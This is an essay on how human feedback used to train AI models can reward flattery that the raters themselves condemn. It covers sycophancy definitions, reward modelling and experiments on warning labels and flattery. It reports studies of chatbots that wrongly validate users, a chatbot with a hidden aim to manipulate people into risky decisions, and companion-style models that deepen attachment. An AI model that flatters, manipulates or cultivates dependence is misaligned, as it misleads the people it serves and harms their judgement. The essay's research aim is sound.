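# What human feedback records when people condemn a behaviour that still moves them

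## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from human feedback. People compare or rate an assistant's answers, and developers use those judgements to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. The method relies on people giving high ratings to the things they want an assistant to do. They usually do, but flattery can be an exception. A person can sincerely say that they do not want software to flatter, manipulate or hook them, and then enjoy a flattering answer, rate it highly and be persuaded by it. Anyone who trains an assistant on that person's feedback needs to know which of these reactions the feedback recorded, and which the assistant should learn from.

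In an invented case, a woman plans to leave her job and start a meal-delivery company. She pastes her business plan into an assistant and asks for blunt criticism, adding that she has no patience for flattery. She sees two answers side by side and is asked to pick the better one. One points out that the plan makes a profit only if the average customer stays for two years, and that nothing in it supports that figure. The other calls the plan original and thorough and suggests a launch date. She picks the flattering answer and comes away more confident in the plan than before.

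### Four senses of preference

The word "preference" could stand for any of four things about this founder.

Her *stated disapproval* is what she says against a kind of behaviour when someone asks her about it in general or by description. She objected to flattery by name, but the answer she later picked was not labelled as flattery, so she could keep her objection and still fail to apply it to that answer.

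Her *momentary preference* is the choice or rating she gives during the interaction or right after it. Here it favours the praise.

*Susceptibility* is how far a behaviour changes a person's beliefs, choices or return visits, whether or not the person approves of it. The founder's confidence went up, but that alone does not establish how much the flattery contributed, because finishing the plan and showing it to anyone might also have cheered her. *Measured influence* is the change a behaviour causes, estimated against a comparison group or a reference answer, and one conversation with one founder provides neither. Influence is not bad in itself. The critical answer she had asked for would also have changed her mind if she had accepted it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behaviour change from what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a person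 ends up with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions that do not fit their values. By that standard, the problem is that the founder now believes something unfounded about her customers, not that an assistant influenced her.

Her *idealized preference* is what she would want under specified better conditions. Philosophers tend to specify full information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning, as in Richard Arneson's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes. Nobody can observe such a preference directly. The closest thing anyone could collect is *reflective endorsement*, the approval a person actually gives, or keeps, after thinking an answer over with the relevant facts in view. For example, the founder might rate both answers again a week later with the industry's customer-retention figures next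 to her.

It may be wrong to treat the blunt request as the founder's real wish and the rating as a lapse. People sometimes ask for harsh criticism because serious people are supposed to want it, and a nervous founder with a sound plan might do better with encouragement. In this case, though, the flattering answer is bad because the plan has a flaw.

### When agreement is sycophancy

Researchers call the fault in that answer *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when the case calls for correction or doubt. In its older sense, the word implies a person who fawns insincerely to gain favour. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that this sense assumes human motives. A language model's answer can do the same damage without a motive, so definitions for AI are mostly based on the answer.

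*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several of these definitions. One, from Ajeya Cotra in 2021, describes people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" without regard to the long term. A later and more popular definition describes a model that gives answers that match the user's beliefs instead of truthful ones. The popular definition works well for a question with a known answer, but it fits the founder badly because "original and thorough" is not a claim anyone can look up.

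Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a test that does not depend on a factual error. An answer is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user gives a cue, by expressing or implying a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves.
2. The answer shifts towards that cue, for instance by endorsing it, by praising without grounds, or by going ahead as if a doubtful premise were true.
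3. The shift costs something in what they call epistemic integrity, such as factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, or a correction that the case required.

The flattering answer meets all three conditions. The founder presented the plan as hers and as ready, and the answer praised it without giving reasons and did not mention the unsupported two-year retention figure. A warm reply that admired the work and then raised that figure would not count, because it fails the third condition. An answer would also not count if it agreed with her because she was right or changed course after she supplied new evidence. Applied consistently, the test should also cover an answer that invented faults in a sound plan because she had asked for bluntness, since her request is also a cue.

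The third condition matters most, and applying it requires someone who knows, in this case, that two years is a long time for a meal-delivery customer to stay. The founder's own reaction cannot settle whether an answer was sycophantic, which is a problem for a training method that starts from users' reactions.

Two further distinctions matter for the business plan. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement (whether a model adopts the user's position) from praise (how highly it rates the position, the work or the person). The founder's case mainly involves praise. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns against using a single sycophancy score, because two models may agree with users equally often for different reasons and need different fixes.

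### How human feedback trains an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic process that uses ratings like the founder's into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. A formula links the choices to the scores, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the last step, the assistant generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't read most of these new answers, so the reward model applies the patterns it learned from the ratings, including any tendency to favour praise, to conversations that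 no annotator saw.

An *annotator* is anyone whose comparisons or ratings become training data. Some are paid workers who follow long written instructions. Others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or who pick between two answers as the founder did. Some interfaces also ask annotators to rate how strong their preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to which answer was preferred before they train the reward model. Lambert also cautions that "chosen" means better than the alternative on the screen, not necessarily correct.

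If the company uses the founder's choice for training, the record contains her prompt, the two answers and which one she chose. The prompt includes her request for blunt criticism, but she chose the flattering answer, so the example trains the reward model to score praise highly as a reply to someone who asks for bluntness. The record doesn't include her increased confidence or what happened to her own company. She was also judging answers to her own prompt about her own work. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.

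Current training draws on more than clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. Developers also use AI judges. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Rubrics work similarly, with a checklist written for the particular prompt. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know how the leading laboratories balance human and AI judgements, though the laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Sharma and colleagues also describe human feedback as central to the later stages of training.

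Written principles let developers train an assistant on people's stated disapproval, which they can't do when ratings are the only signal. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and an AI judge that applied it to the founder's two answers might well prefer the one she rejected. The assistant would then be trained on both what people say about flattery and how they rate it, and its behaviour would depend on how heavily the developers weighted each.

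### Choices as evidence of preference

Economists have argued for most of a century over whether a choice like the founder's shows what a person wants. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and leaving mental states out of the theory. Under this approach, called *revealed preference*, a consumer who takes one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she took. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) starts from the same example. Economists can then test whether a set of choices is consistent. Someone who picks one option over another from one menu should not pick the second over the first from a different menu.

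People break this rule for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but takes it if there is also an orange. Similarly, the founder might have passed over the flattering answer if a third, absurdly fawning answer had been shown with it and made the trick obvious.

Some economists hold that preferences are just patterns of choice. Their opponents reply that preferences are states of mind, and that a choice also depends on what the chooser believes. The founder, for example, may have picked the flattering answer because she enjoyed it, knowing it was flattery. Or she may have been trying to reward accuracy and mistaken it for the more accurate assessment. Her click is the same in both cases. Better information would correct the mistake, but might not reduce the enjoyment.

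In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call a person's actual interests "normative preferences". They list five conditions that make revealed preferences more likely to diverge from normative ones: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects spread over time. At least three of these apply to a first-time founder comparing two assessments of a financial plan. The problem is complex, she has little experience of it, and the praise is pleasant now while the harm comes later.

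Training from human feedback brought these difficulties into tools that engineers had built for other purposes. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the optimization methods to control problems, where success has a definite meaning, such as using the least energy. The methods rely on a stable reward for a given action, but human preferences drift and depend on how the options are presented.

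### What an assistant could follow instead

If a choice is only partial evidence of what a person wants, a designer has to say what else an assistant might follow. Gabriel (2020) sets out six possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, and several of them call for different responses in the founder's case.

| Target | What the assistant does, on Gabriel's definition | What it might mean for the founder |
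|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Criticize the plan bluntly |
| Expressed intentions | What the person intends it to do | Find the weak points before she spends her savings |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Praise the plan |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Raise the retention figure |
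| Interest or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Perhaps advise her to keep her job for now |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Be honest with her, and consider the relatives who would lend her money |

Gabriel objects to revealed preferences for three reasons: people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or heavily discounting the future; some of their preferences concern how other people should live; and people with few opportunities learn to want little. Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but only by correcting what people actually choose, and a well-informed person can still want something harmful. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, answer that Gabriel dismisses idealized preferences too quickly.

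Gabriel's list partly overlaps with the four senses of preference. A momentary preference is a narrow kind of revealed preference, taken from one click. Idealized preferences are close to Gabriel's informed preferences. Stated disapproval resembles an instruction, though a person can disapprove of flattery in general without telling an assistant to avoid it. Susceptibility understandably has no counterpart on the list, since hardly anyone would propose that an assistant should do whatever changes people most. A measurement of influence is more useful as a reason to trust a rating less when the answer has swayed the person who gave it.

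Flattery is the best-studied example, but the same split appears wherever a behaviour can win people over while they disapprove of it. Suppose the assistant persuaded the founder to sign a lease by citing only the evidence in favour. She would say that she hates manipulation, but she would also find the argument convincing, and people tend to rate convincing arguments well. Successful persuasion can therefore remove the complaint that might have exposed it. Engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, shows up more in return visits than in ratings. If every reply ended with a tempting question and the founder came back each night, her usage log would look like a satisfied customer's, even if she told her friends that she wanted her evenings back. Designers of recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, faced this problem before chatbot designers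 did, and Lambert and colleagues point to that field's long-running dispute over whether to serve people's stated or implied preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a click may neither benefit the person nor reflect anything they value.

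## Why disapproval does not stop influence

Suppose the founder had seen a banner above her chat warning that the assistant might agree with her even when she was wrong. She could have believed the warning, trusted the assistant less and still gone ahead with the launch. The banner gives her a reason to revise her opinion of the assistant but not of her plan, because it contains no information about how long meal-delivery customers stay.

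Researchers have tested warnings of this kind in several settings. The warnings did little to reduce the influence of an AI system that agreed with people, but did rather more when the system argued for something they did not already believe.

### Labels on a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 2,610. Participants had to recognize at least one of four kinds of dispute from their own lives, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant then discussed the real conflict with a chatbot in an eight-turn live chat. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable, justified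 and morally acceptable, and not to suggest actions such as apologizing unless the user asked about them.

The researchers assigned people at random to four conditions, which differed only in the banner above the chat:

- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label warned that the chatbot might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong.
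- The impact label repeated that warning and added that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

After the chat, participants rated the chatbot. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they had been and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The last three answers measured their willingness to repair the conflict.

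The table gives each label's effect as a difference from the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A minus sign means a lower score, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | No reliable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
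| Perceived objectivity | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of answers | No reliable change | No reliable change | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of returning | No reliable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
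| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

People who read that the chatbot might be sycophantic trusted it less, thought it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they were about as sure that they were in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as everyone else.

The two sets of results differ less than the paper's title suggests. The impact label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and belief in being right by 0.09, which was not. Before collecting data, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would care about, and they would accept that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. For willingness to repair, the intervals for the basic and impact labels clearly rule it out. The basic label's result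 for belief in being right is borderline, and the other three intervals include improvements of up to 0.17 to 0.20. So the labels did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence, but the experiment does not rule out a small reduction.

A larger limit of the design is that every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much influence there was for a label to remove. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea, because it reports an earlier experiment with almost the same chat. In that experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those it endorsed rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on the seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to repair the conflict. Judging from the published confidence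 intervals, these differences are very roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. On that conversion, the two explicit labels removed about a seventh of the effect on belief in being right, and at best about a third.

Even that comparison may overstate how much influence the labels had to remove, because the other chatbot took the opposite side. Part of the 1.03-point difference could come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than endorsement raising it. Cheng and colleagues did not use a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral answers as quiet approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare sycophantic and neutral chatbots, in a study of 1,099 people. One sycophantic conversation did not lead participants to blame the other person more or to consider that person's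 perspective less. If most people are already fairly sure they were right before such a chat, and are equally sure afterwards, a label has little influence to remove. The warning-label experiment measured this confidence only after the chat, so its data cannot show whether it changed.

The failure of the basic label is less surprising because knowing that software wrote an argument doesn't show whether the argument is sound, and because two other experiments found the same. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. They trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply worse, yet a sycophantic reply swayed them just as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found something similar for policy arguments, which moved people's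 views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or human author, 94.6% believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far their views moved.

### Seeing through flattery and liking it anyway

It is harder to explain why the explicit labels did not stop the influence, because they identified the fault. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's deliberate assessment of a chatbot, while the flattery works through their feelings. They cite older research on insincere compliments between people and businesses.

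Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wanted to know whether people still respond favourably to flattery when they recognize it. They showed participants a department-store leaflet that praised the reader's fashion sense. Participants overwhelmingly recognized the praise as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

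An account from the researchers' university, HKUST (2010), describes three experiments. In one, people who had five seconds to answer each question rated the store and its flattering leaflet far more favourably than people who could take as long as they liked. In another, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. In the third, participants also received bad news about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes, which lowered their considered opinion of it but left their quick, favourable reaction intact.

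Psychologists call this pattern *dual attitudes*. A person has an automatic reaction to something (the implicit attitude) and a considered judgement of it (the explicit attitude). The judgement overrides the reaction without erasing it, so the reaction takes over again when the person is rushed or the reasons for the judgement have faded.

The results can be read in other ways. Hurried answers may just be careless, and after three days people may have remembered the store but forgotten why they distrusted it. Psychologists also disagree about whether the mind holds two attitudes or a single one with a doubt attached. On any of these readings, the delay still made people more favourable to the flatterer, so waiting may not produce wiser ratings. If the founder rates the two answers again after three days, with nothing new in front of her, she may remember a pleasant assistant and forget her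 doubts about it.

Chan and Sengupta also found that the leaflet did not sway people who had first written about a trait they valued in themselves, and that its flattery worked better on people who had written about something they wanted to change. This suggests that flattery appeals to a wish to think well of oneself, which is stronger in people who have just been reminded of a fault. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly may be in that state.

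Computers can produce the same effect. In an experiment with 41 people, Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had a computer give its users sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback during a shared task. The flattered users knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance. They still felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than those who got generic feedback. Their responses were much like those of people who received sincere praise. With about 14 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. More recently, Chai, Li and Huang, in *Machine talk*, found across five studies that consumers were more receptive to flattery from service robots than from people, because a robot seemed to have no motive. If people assume the same of chatbots, a banner identifying the chatbot as a machine could make its flattery easier to accept.

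Recognized flattery can also count against the flatterer. *Poisoned Praise* reports that people in power sometimes discount a subordinate's compliments and think worse of the subordinate for them. But a manager can think less of an employee for flattering her about a speech and still feel a little more pleased with it.

The theory of dual attitudes only partly fits the warning-label results. Chan and Sengupta found that people's considered opinion of the flatterer went down while their automatic one stayed up. In the label experiment, people's considered opinion of the chatbot also went down, but the belief that did not change was about themselves, and they reported it deliberately, with no time limit. The theory can explain this only if the good feeling from the chat also affects a considered judgement about a quarrel. The experiment did not measure automatic reactions, so this is a guess.

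### Feeling understood, and thinking the warning is for others

The labels also did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. A person can read that a chatbot validates everyone and still feel understood by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues think sycophancy may influence people through these feelings.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues offers some support. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to ask it for advice relative to their friends and family. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, attributed 59% of this shift to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations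 helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty did not account for the shift.

This evidence concerns where people turn for advice, not whether they think they were right in a quarrel. The researchers also randomly assigned the chatbot but not the feeling of being understood, so people who already liked their chatbot may have reported both feeling understood and wanting its advice. A firmer test would compare two chatbots that endorse the user equally, one in warm language and one in cold. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test, varying whether a reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. That counts against the idea that a warm tone produces the influence, though a coldly worded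 endorsement might still make someone feel understood.

Another explanation is the *third-person effect*, the tendency to accept that a bias affects other people while doubting that it affects oneself. A participant could agree that sycophantic chatbots mislead users and still believe that this chatbot had described this quarrel fairly. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues compare it to public health, where people act on a risk only once they feel personally at risk. The effect is well documented for mass media, but the label experiment did not ask participants whether the warning applied to them. They marked down their own chatbot, so they must have applied the warning to it to some degree, but they may not have applied it to their own judgement. Asking people to estimate how far the chat had swayed them, and how far it would sway an average user, would help test this.

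The researchers also suggest that a label may make people more willing to rely on the system by making them feel they understand how it works.

A simpler reason may be that a label warning that a reply might just be agreeing with the user does not supply the missing criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who discounts such a reply still has not heard that point of view, and falls back on the opinion they brought to the chat, which was often that they were right. Even if the founder completely distrusted the praise, she would still have a business plan she already liked.

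### Warnings that worked

If that explanation is right, warnings should work better when the AI system pushes people away from their existing views, because people who discount its argument then return to those views. Two experiments from autumn 2026 fit this prediction.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their view on a political question, talked with a language model instructed to change it, and gave their view again. The model argued against their initial position, or in a random direction if they started near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut attitude change by about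 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), a modest reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take did not significantly improve on the general warning. The warnings also did not significantly lower trust in generative AI as a whole, so resisting an argument does not seem to require a general loss of trust.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a much more specific intervention. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who wanted help managing money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the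 phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM, compared with 3.3 points with it.

DISARM's benefit of 0.50 standard deviations is larger than older research on warnings would predict. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that put the average benefit of warning people about persuasion, or first exposing them to weakened versions of the arguments, at 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. But the interface read the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real interface would not have access to. When the researchers instead asked a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels agreed with theirs barely more often than chance.

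Even with every tactic marked, participants' opinions of the chatbot changed more than their plans did. DISARM lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations and people's intention to act on its advice by 0.52. Participants who had been warned carried on the conversation without resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. People who carried on without resisting tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, though this is only a correlation.

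The contrast with the label experiment is more likely to come from whether the chatbot agreed with people or argued with them than from how specific the warning was or whether the subject was politics. DISARM pointed to particular phrases in the user's own conversation, so people could see how a reply was influencing them. This may have overcome the feeling that a warning is meant for somebody else. The label experiment's banner gave only a general caution, but Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, and it worked. Politics does not explain the difference either, since Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to curb the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produced in political discussions. The studies used different models, measures and participants, so a direct test would give the same warning to two groups, one whose chatbot agrees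 with them and one whose chatbot argues back.

A warning that made people dismiss everything an assistant told them would also deprive them of good advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), advice from AI improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. On average, it also brought different people's choices closer together, whereas a pure echo chamber would have pushed them apart. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence but did not reverse it. If the founder learned to ignore an assistant because it was wrong about her customers, she would also lose its correct advice about her tax forms.

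### Liking less and wanting more

People's enjoyment of an AI system can also diverge from their desire to keep using it, just as their opinion of it can diverge from its effect on their beliefs. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but someone may keep reaching for a phone that has stopped being fun. In severe addictions, a person may go on wanting a drug that gives little pleasure and does serious harm.

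Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. They built five versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how relationship-seeking they were. To do this, they used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. At the strong end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed personal interest in the user, while at the weak end it was cold and formal. Each participant talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British policy.

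After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more than they had at first. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

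Meanwhile, the signs of wanting grew. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, but faster with those versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. At the end of the month, people who had used those versions also reported a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by nearly 6 points after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. The month of warm conversations had no detectable benefit for participants' emotional or social health.

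For most people, liking and wanting still moved in the same direction, but about 23% showed the worrying combination of liking the AI less and feeling more distress at parting from it. Some people who used the colder versions showed it too, and the researchers estimated that relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case for every 23 people who used it. Moderately relationship-seeking versions scored highest on both appeal and attachment, while the most intense version put people off.

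The trial also casts some doubt on the idea that feeling understood keeps people coming back. Participants' sense that the AI understood and connected with them declined over the month, and it did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A similar feeling grew in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. The results may not conflict, because the trials asked different questions and one tested chatbots that affirmed people's views while the other tested chatbots that sought their friendship. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress rose while felt understanding fell, so something else must have sustained the distress.

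Enjoying an AI less is not the same as morally disapproving of it. Someone can get bored with an assistant's jokes without objecting to them, or enjoy every joke while believing that no company should build software to act like a friend. Kirk and colleagues measured how much people enjoyed the AI and whether they wanted more of it, but did not ask whether it ought to behave that way. The trial therefore shows that people's attachment outlasted some of their pleasure, but not that they resisted the attachment on principle.

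The timing of feedback matters for training, whichever kind of split is involved. Developers usually collect preferences within a single interaction, which is when the warm versions led by 11 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Counting return visits might not correct the error, because people can keep wanting something after they stop liking it.

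## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

To train on choices like the founder's, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe fitting it as the most common way to estimate what people value from their comparisons. It gives every answer a reward, r, and links the rewards of two answers to the probability that a person picks the first:

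P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the difference in reward. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The difference in reward equals the *log-odds* of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of being picked to B's.

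Training infers the rewards from people's choices. For each comparison, the reward model receives a penalty, which is larger the lower the probability it gave to the answer the person picked. If the founder picks the flattering answer, the penalty is 1.31 if the model gave that answer a 27% chance and 0.31 if it gave it a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as possible. If people pick flattering answers over otherwise equal plain ones in 562 of 1,000 comparisons, the best fit gives the flattering answers a reward 0.25 higher.

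Only differences in reward matter, because adding 10 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged. The lead of 0.25 means that people picked flattery slightly more than half the time. Later training can turn even a small lead into a habit of flattering, so it matters why people picked flattery.

### One choice rate, several explanations

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how someone who condemns flattery could produce that lead. Real people may not combine their reactions so neatly.

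Suppose the founder compares two answers that differ only in flattery. The flattery has an endorsed value, *e*, which is how much better or worse she considers an answer for being flattering when she thinks about it calmly. It also has a momentary attraction, *p*, which is how strongly it appeals to her as she reads. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much the attraction counts when she chooses. The log-odds of her picking the flattering answer are then:

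wp + (1 − w)e

Let e be −1, so that she disapproves of flattery, and let p be 1.5. She would pick the flattering answer 27% of the time if she went entirely by her considered view, and 82% of the time if she went entirely by attraction. Once w exceeds 0.4, she picks it more than half the time. At w = 0.5 the log-odds are 0.25, so she picks it 56.2% of the time even though she disapproves of flattery.

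Other people could produce the same figure for quite different reasons.

| Explanation | w | p | e | Flattery chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She condemns flattery, finds it fairly attractive and gives the attraction half the weight | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 56.2% |
| She condemns flattery and mostly follows her considered view, but finds flattery very attractive | 0.25 | 4 | −1 | 56.2% |
| She mildly approves of flattery, and attraction plays no part | 0 | any | 0.25 | 56.2% |
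| 56.2% of people always choose flattery and the rest never do | – | – | – | 56.2% |

A reward model fitted to these choices would give flattery the same lead of 0.25 in every row. But the assistant should stop flattering people in the first two rows, while a little flattery would be welcome in the third. In the fourth, it should find out which kind of person it is talking to.

The choice rate does not even limit how strongly the founder might object to flattery. With w at 0.5, an endorsed value of −5 and an attraction of 5.5 also produce 56.2%. The choice rate is one observed number that depends on three unknowns, so someone who fiercely objects to flattery can leave the same record as someone who rather likes it.

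Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only measure the 56.2% more precisely. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* with language models that judge other models' answers and often favour elaborate ones. A common correction gives each answer a quality score, adds a bonus if the answer is elaborate, and tries to estimate both. But a developer could add any amount to the quality score of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from the bonus without changing any predicted choice. In 48 sets of judgements, the comparisons contained no information about the size of the bonus, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. The same algebra would apply to human judges.

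### Why behaviour does not reveal what someone wants

The two-value model is a small case of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to work out both.

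They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because for any set of wants there is a possible planner that ignores them and still produces the observed behaviour. The founder might want praise and pursue it competently, want criticism and reliably choose the opposite, or want nothing and click out of habit. Their result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

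One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples involves flattery. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a strong hand, but Bob's confident betting suggests that he has an even stronger one. Alice decides to call, which ends the hand and settles who wins the money. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and trust his confidence. These opposite wants lead to the same call. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which she wants, but they point out that this inference depends on many assumptions people already make about one another.

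*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result and tests it in simulations. A simulated user repeatedly picks from several options and learns which ones work, but misperceives some outcomes. Suppose an option works 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. She will behave exactly like a user with accurate perception whose option works 70% of the time, if both start with the same expectations and learn the same way. The researchers used standard classification algorithms to try to identify the users who misperceived outcomes, with up to 800 choices per user. The algorithms were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

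This result covers only biases that stay fixed. Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, changes as their beliefs change. Whether passive observation could detect it remains an open question.

### What a reward model averages

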